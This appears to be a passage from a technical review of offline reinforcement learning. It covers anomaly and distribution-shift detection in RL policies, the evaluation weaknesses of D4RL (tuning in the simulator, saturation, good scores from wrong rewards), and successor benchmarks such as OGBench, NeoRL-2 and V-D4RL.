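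The AUROC for the main-engine fault may be low partly because the benchmark labels every step after the fault begins as anomalous, including those where the main engine is off and the movement is normal. If the engine fired on 30% of the steps labelled anomalous, a detector that flagged exactly those steps would have an AUROC of only 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

### Comparing scores at the same timestep

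A detector's score can change during a normal run. A landing spacecraft spends the early steps falling and the later ones near or on the ground, so a score that rises near the ground is higher late in the run even without a fault. A test that compares scores from before and after a fault would wrongly count this rise as successful detection.

Mittag and colleagues instead rerun the policy from the same random seed without the fault and compare the two runs at the same timestep, such as step 300 of each. With this method, the AUROC of Lyapunov divergence fell from 0.901 to 0.539, and PEDM's fell from 0.935 to 0.874. On runs with no fault, Lyapunov divergence still separated early from late steps with an AUROC of 0.812.

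A deployed robot has no fault-free copy to compare with, but its detector can learn the normal score for each timestep. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, a November 2026 study by the same team, tests such a detector in six environments with 10 policies each. The recommended version, ACTI-Forward, uses one model to predict the next state, compares each error with the normal level for that timestep, and averages over 20 steps. In tests of a closely related version, the averaging helped most, raising the AUROC by 0.040, while the adjustment for timestep added 0.009. That version's mean AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.905 for DEXTER.

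These averages cover only the four anomalies that the team could vary reliably in every environment, and three of those are sensor faults. Delayed observations were left out because, in four environments including the half-cheetah, longer delays sometimes altered the data less than shorter ones, possibly because the movements repeat and a reading from one full stride ago can closely resemble the current one.

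### What a guarantee covers

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) build a detector from five conditional VAEs trained to reconstruct the next state given the current one. They set the threshold at the δ-quantile of the reconstruction errors on further steps in the training environment. The detector raises an alarm if all five errors for a new step exceed this threshold. According to the paper, this guarantees a recall of 1 − δ.

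The method uses conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from the ranks of past scores. If a new error comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, it exceeds the threshold with probability about 1 − δ. But the recorded errors all come from normal steps, so drawing any conclusion about abnormal steps requires assuming that they tend to produce errors at least as large as normal steps do.

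Even then, the guarantee is weak. With δ = 0.05, a single VAE would flag at least 95% of abnormal steps, but also about 95% of normal ones. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed recall brings many false alarms, and use five VAEs to reduce their number. If the five errors were independent, requiring all of them to exceed the threshold would lower both the false-positive rate and the guaranteed recall to 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

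The guarantee also requires a large calibration set that represents normal operation. The detector can still be useful without the guarantee. Its AUROC for detecting altered environments was between 0.73 and 0.81 on four tasks, higher than PEDM's on each. These results do not test the guarantee, because AUROC does not depend on δ.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) record a robot's scores during successful runs and use conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold for each moment of the task. This guarantees a limit on how often new successful runs trigger false alarms, provided the new runs resemble the recorded ones. It does not guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of failures.

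### Policies trained offline

The benchmarks above and the tests by Aljaafari and colleagues and Prashant and colleagues all use policies that learned by interacting with a simulator, not offline, and none uses D4RL data. The D4RL tests in *Beyond Penalization* use stored samples, not a running policy. Xu and colleagues come closest to the offline setting, because their robots learn from a fixed set of human demonstrations, though by imitation rather than from rewards.

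The signals used to detect shift should also work for policies trained offline, since a sticking wheel causes prediction errors however the policy was trained. The thresholds may not transfer, because the detectors in OOD-RL-Bench learn what is normal from runs of the same policy that they later monitor. Before an offline policy first runs, only the behaviour policy's data are available, and the new policy is supposed to act differently.

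In the CUSUM example, suppose the new policy often drives through a corridor with little data, where the dynamics model's average error is 1.5 centimetres instead of 1.0. The sum then grows by about 0.3 per step and triggers an alarm after seven steps, although nothing is broken. A density detector would have a similar problem there. It would help to record some supervised runs of the new policy and recalibrate the detector on them, as Xu and colleagues do, but this requires running the policy before the detector is ready.

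Recalibration also means deciding which unfamiliar behaviour is acceptable. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) sets its first threshold from stored demonstrations alone, then uses a vision-language model to dismiss harmless anomalies. An offline policy would need a similar distinction, because a route better than any in the data can look as unfamiliar as a fault.

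## What D4RL scores leave untested, and the benchmarks that followed

Most papers on offline methods don't test detection directly. They use a D4RL score as evidence that a method handles unfamiliar states and actions, but a policy can also score well because its designers tuned it in the simulator, or because the recorded data already favour good behaviour.

### Little room at the top

Park and colleagues describe D4RL's running-robot tasks as relatively simple and saturated, meaning that the better methods all score about the same. The expert datasets leave the least room for improvement. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) cloned the expert data, and the resulting policies scored 110.6 on the hopper, 108.3 on the walker and 92.9 on the half-cheetah. ATAC, which judges a policy by deliberately pessimistic Q-values, scored 111.1, 110.2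 and 94.0. Cloning uses no Q-values and so avoids errors in them, and it came within two points of ATAC on all three datasets.

A low score doesn't always mean there is room to improve. DOSER scored 67.5 on halfcheetah-medium, but nobody knows the highest score achievable with that dataset. The reference score of 100 comes from an agent that was free to explore.

### Tuning in the simulator

Many papers still choose their settings by testing policies in the simulator. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, point out that this is a different problem from purely offline learning, and that papers rarely report how many test episodes they used. Some papers also choose settings separately for each dataset. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025), for example, sets one coefficient to 0.1 for halfcheetah-random and 3 for hopper-medium-replay.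 Jackson and colleagues argue that changing the settings for each task amounts to proposing a new method each time. They define a method as an algorithm with a fixed range for every setting.

Their protocol counts the test episodes:

1. Train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the fixed range.
2. Pick eight of them and run one episode at a time, using a standard rule to decide which policy to try next.
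3. After each episode, take the policy that looks best so far and record its true average return.
4. Repeat the selection 500 times and average the results.

This gives the expected performance after a given number of test episodes, such as 10 or 100. Of ten algorithms tested on nine D4RL datasets, none did well on all nine. ReBRAC was best for at least one episode count on five datasets, and IQL on four. Outside the running-robot tasks, MOPO, MOReL and a third model-based method never ranked above sixth and did not beat behavior cloning. The uncertainty penalty may not be the main reason for their poor results. When Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's dynamics model but trained the policy with ReBRAC, the combination beat the other model-based methods on six datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three.

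More testing can even lead to a worse choice. On hopper-medium, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average return than others but a higher best episode. Suppose policy A always scores 90, while policy B scores 100 in 60% of episodes and 40 in the other 40%, for an average of 76. After one episode each, B looks better 60% of the time. With three policies like B, the chance that at least one outscores A rises to 94%.

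*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) found that behavioural cloning, a simple method, is often preferable when test episodes are scarce.

### Rankings under a common budget

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison so far in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, mostly from Minari, using nearly a million hours of processor time. They also tuned the algorithms in the simulator, but gave most of them about 200 trials per dataset.

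Tuning changed the ranking of the algorithms as well as their scores. On 49 datasets, BCQ beat IQL with the original papers' settings but lost to it after tuning. The choice of settings caused more variation than the random seed in 92% of algorithm-dataset combinations, so running more seeds does not make up for trying only a few settings. In the robot and maze tasks, 25 to 50 trials produced most of the improvement in score, but the ranking took more trials to stabilize.

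The choice of datasets can also change which algorithm ranks first. Omi and colleagues drew random groups of 12 from their 57 datasets with continuous actions, and 24% of these groups had a different winner from the full set. With groups of 20, the share was still 15%. By searching through such groups, they found, for each of three algorithms, a set of 10 to 12 datasets on which it ranked first. Many D4RL comparisons use only the nine or 12 datasets for the running robots, which resemble each other more than the datasets in a random group would.

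Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions, performed best overall on the 57 datasets. It uses no rewards, so it needs no protection against extrapolation error. CQL came last. Its original code did about as well as the retuned version on the tasks where Omi and colleagues compared them.

The scoring scale probably favors imitation. A score of 1 is the dataset's average return, and one of the study's two summary measures counts only shortfalls below 1. It therefore does not reflect any improvement on the data, which is the purpose of offline reinforcement learning. On the running robots and similar tasks, IQL came first by the other measure, the average of the middle half of the scores.

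### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li and colleagues tested how much D4RL scores depend on the rewards in the training data. They replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained five algorithms on the altered data and scored the resulting policies by the true reward. The table gives ATAC's normalised scores, averaged over 10 seeds.

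| Data | Average in the data | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
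| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On hopper-medium, all three wrong rewards gave better policies than the true one. The hopper earns reward for staying upright and moving forward, so the negated reward penalises it for both. The policy trained on the negated reward still scored 91.5. With zero reward, the hopper stayed up for an average of 999.7 of the 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the data and 808 for the policy trained on the true reward. In the same experiments, IQL scored only 57.4 with the true reward.

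#### Pessimism and the length of the recordings

Li and colleagues explain this by two effects acting together. A pessimistic algorithm assigns a low value to anything outside the data, so the policy learns to stay within the data for as long as possible, which they call a survival instinct. In hopper-medium, recordings end when the robot falls, and longer recordings have higher returns, so a policy that only learns to stay within the data also hops well.

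Suppose the negated reward is −1 per step, γ is 0.99, and the algorithm values any state outside the data at −200. Staying inside forever is worth −100. Leaving after n steps is worth

−100 · (1 − γⁿ) − 200 · γⁿ = −100 − 100γⁿ

which is about −190 for 10 steps and −105 for 300. The policy does best by staying upright, even though every step costs it something. If the algorithm valued unknown states at only −50, leaving after 10 steps would be worth about −55, and the policy would learn to fall over as soon as it could. The effect therefore needs strong pessimism.

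It also needs the right data. All half-cheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so staying inside the data doesn't favour the better ones. On halfcheetah-medium, training with the wrong rewards gave about the same score as cloning. On medium-expert it gave a much lower score, since nothing steered the policy toward the expert half. The true reward helped a lot on the replay datasets, which contain many ways of staying upright, some of them slow.

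Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the data cover a good policy, the algorithm is pessimistic enough, and every policy that stays within the data does well, then training on any of a class of wrong rewards still produces a near-optimal policy. They show that MOPO and MOReL, among others, are pessimistic in the required way.

The bias can come simply from how episodes are recorded. In 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a separate benchmark, Li and colleagues ended each episode as soon as the arm succeeded. On the target-reaching task, ATAC then succeeded 86% of the time with the true reward and 81% with the negated one, while cloning succeeded 59% of the time. They note that the original version, in which every episode runs for 500 steps, generally has no such bias.

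#### Weaknesses of the experiment

Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for each dataset and reward type and kept the one whose policy scored best on the true reward. Someone who had only the wrong reward could not select policies this way.

They also deleted the recorded falls from the hopper and walker data when training on wrong rewards, because otherwise a policy could "stay in the data" by falling. With the true reward on walker2d-medium, deleting the falls barely changed ATAC's score, from 86.8 to 86.4, but cut CQL's from 81.4 to 2.1. CQL scored 2.0 with zero reward. That failure therefore seems to come from the missing falls, and is weak evidence of how much CQL depends on the reward.

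Li and colleagues warn that diverse data can hurt when the reward is unreliable. Park and colleagues later recommended broad coverage, which seems to conflict with that warning. ATAC's hopper results fit both views. With the true reward, ATAC scored higher on the varied medium-replay data than on medium (101.5 against 84.8), but with the negated reward it scored much lower on medium-replay (48.1 against 91.5).

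#### What a high score says about OOD handling

A high hopper score may well show that a method avoids unfamiliar states, since this is what the survival instinct does. It doesn't show that the method can distinguish harmful departures from useful ones, or that it uses the reward well. A crude penalty on everything unfamiliar could produce much the same score as an accurate detector.

Li and colleagues recommend training each method on wrong rewards as well as the true one. They also propose a measure of how much a dataset favours good behaviour by itself:

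estimated bias = J\* / (J\* − lowest score with a wrong reward)

where J\* is the best achievable score. With J\* set to 100, ATAC's results give about 11.8 for hopper-medium and 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium. A gain over cloning on the half-cheetah is therefore better evidence that a method can improve on its data.

### One simulator for the data and the test

D4RL tests a policy in the simulator that produced its data, where the physics is almost entirely deterministic. Repeating a recorded action in exactly the same state gives the same result, so the scores don't penalize a method for treating a lucky outcome as a reliable one. Suppose a shortcut across a waxed floor works once in ten tries, and the dataset contains only the successful crossing. Copying that crossing would usually fail in a real building but succeed every time in a deterministic simulator.

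Jackson and colleagues note that earlier model-based methods use the simulator's own rule for when an episode ends, so their learned models don't have to infer from the data which postures count as a fall.

*NeoRL* (2021) argues that a gap remains between earlier benchmarks and real-world use, and introduces a benchmark intended to be closer to practice. It compares algorithms with the behaviour policy with its random actions switched off. This is a stricter baseline than the average return of the data, because removing random actions may improve a controller without any learning.

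### Goal-reaching and stitching in OGBench

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) requires policies that can reach any goal on request. It has eight types of environment and 85 datasets, covering mazes, robot-arm tasks and drawing. The data contain no rewards. Each task has five test goals, and the score is the average success rate.

OGBench's tasks are much longer than D4RL's. The longest D4RL AntMaze route takes about 400 steps, while a humanoid robot in OGBench needs about 3,000. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 400 steps away is multiplied by 0.018, and one 3,000 steps away by less than a trillionth. Some OGBench puzzles require up to 24 separate manipulations, compared with four in D4RL's kitchen tasks. Three of OGBench's environment types include tasks with random dynamics.

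OGBench also tests a stricter kind of stitching, in which the policy must join the start of one trajectory to the end of another to reach a new goal. Researchers often use D4RL's AntMaze to test stitching, but OGBench's comparison table lists it as not requiring this stricter kind, possibly because some AntMaze trajectories already reach the goal.

OGBench's designers aimed to include at least one task of each type on which the best existing method succeeded only 20–30% of the time, so that the benchmark would not saturate quickly. They report that algorithms with similar rankings on earlier benchmarks had very different strengths on OGBench. Researchers can also use it for ordinary offline learning by fixing one goal and adding rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) does this on 50 tasks, half of them locomotion and half manipulation.

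### Cautious data, delays and disturbances

A factory would not let a controller try random actions just to collect varied data. NeoRL therefore collects its data with a more conservative policy, so the data is narrow. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) uses NeoRL's versions of the hopper, walker and half-cheetah tasks, each with low-, medium- and high-quality data. Every task comes with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 trajectories.

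These sizes could help separate rare behaviour from absent behaviour. If a detector flags an action when given 100 trajectories but accepts it when given 10,000, the action was probably just rare. If the detector still flags it with 10,000, the behaviour policy may never take that action.

Tuning on NeoRL also takes a lot of computation. *Mitigating Distribution Shift in Model-based Offline RL via Shifts-aware Reward Learning* (2024) left three baselines out of its NeoRL comparison because they had no published scores and tuning them would have taken too much computing time. Its method, SAMBO, matched or beat the remaining model-based methods.

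NeoRL-2, released in 2025, adds tasks based on industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare, with limited data, delayed effects and outside disturbances. If a heater takes five steps to warm a tank, for example, the next temperature depends on earlier heater settings as well as the present temperature and setting. When a model's input includes only the present step, the effect of those earlier settings looks like randomness, and a detector that can't distinguish randomness from missing data may flag states that the dataset covers well.

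In January 2026, *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* reported the best result on four of the seven NeoRL-2 datasets and the highest total. Among the older methods it compared, TD3+BC did best, ahead of EDAC and several model-based methods. TD3+BC had the lowest average in the comparison on nine D4RL datasets, so progress on D4RL may not carry over to tasks like those in NeoRL-2. TD3+BC uses neither a dynamics model nor ensemble disagreement, which may help when the current state omits important information.

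### Robot data and camera images

*D5RL* (2024) is a proposed successor to D4RL. Omi and colleagues say its designers were responding to saturation on the original tasks. It has more realistic walking and manipulation environments, with data from scripts, from people operating robots remotely, and from "play", in which people move objects around without a set task.

The source of the data can change which method scores best. Omi and colleagues grouped their datasets by source, such as human control, scripts or trained policies, and compared how the methods ranked in each group. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, agreement between groups averaged about 0.17. It was higher, at about 0.26, between random groups of the same sizes. A ranking based on D4RL's running robots, whose data all come from SAC agents, may therefore be a poor guide to how methods rank on human data.

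V-D4RL replaces the robot's joint positions and speeds with camera images. *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022) introduced the benchmark with tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (another set of simulated robots) and data from a range of behaviour policies. The paper also reports that its baselines could generalise in some harder settings that arise only with images.

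Visual distractions add a kind of shift that D4RL's locomotion tasks can't test. If someone repaints a corridor, almost every pixel changes, but the right steering command stays the same. A detector that scores raw images could correctly flag every frame as changed, even though the policy might need no correction. V-D4RL does not yet cover physical robots or complex manipulation.

### Data from different dynamics

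In the DARA tasks of Liu and colleagues, the learner gets a small dataset from the target robot and one ten times as large from an altered robot. The experiments compare training with and without a correction to the rewards. They also include a comparison with a full-sized dataset from the target robot, which roughly shows how much target data the altered robot's data can replace.

ODRL covers more combinations. The original and changed environments can each be available for interaction or only as a fixed dataset. Lyu and colleagues found that no existing method led on every type of dynamics shift. Most of the benchmark still moves policies from one simulator to another, and a real robot may face several changes at once, such as a worn joint and a slippery floor.

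### Reasons to keep using D4RL

D4RL takes little compute to run. With Jackson and colleagues' code, a million training steps on halfcheetah-medium-expert take 1.7 minutes for cloning, 4.0 for IQL and 20.8 for EDAC on a single graphics processor. At that speed, training IQL with ten seeds on nine datasets would take about six hours. Each policy in Omi and colleagues' study took about six hours to train on average, though many used larger networks.

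Researchers can also compare a new method with six years of published results if the dataset versions and tuning budgets match. Such comparisons will become harder as the unmaintained code ages.

Some tasks also remain difficult. For example, IQL and SCAS both averaged less than 70 on AntMaze. Jackson and colleagues found that most of the methods they examined had originally been tested only on the running robots and Adroit. They recommend a set of nine datasets that adds the kitchen, Maze2D and AntMaze and keeps only three for the running robots. This set takes no more compute than the usual nine and is less dominated by tasks where staying upright is enough.

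### Labels for individual states and actions

None of these benchmarks appears to label individual states or actions as out of distribution. D4RL, NeoRL and V-D4RL label whole datasets by the policy that produced them, and OGBench records whether the robot reached its goal. OOD-RL-Bench labels individual steps, but only by whether a fault has begun.

The DARA tasks and ODRL separate data collected in the original environment from data collected in the changed one, but that distinction is not an OOD label either. If the floor becomes more slippery, a hopping robot still moves through the air exactly as before, so its airborne transitions in the changed environment are just as likely in the original one.

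OGBench is the best suited to testing shift detection because it provides tools for regenerating its datasets and a separate validation set for each one. A researcher could delete every transition in one corridor, label the states there as unfamiliar, and count how many the detector flags. The validation data from the other corridors would give the false-positive rate. In the DOGE experiments, similar deletions in AntMaze were used to test policies rather than detectors.
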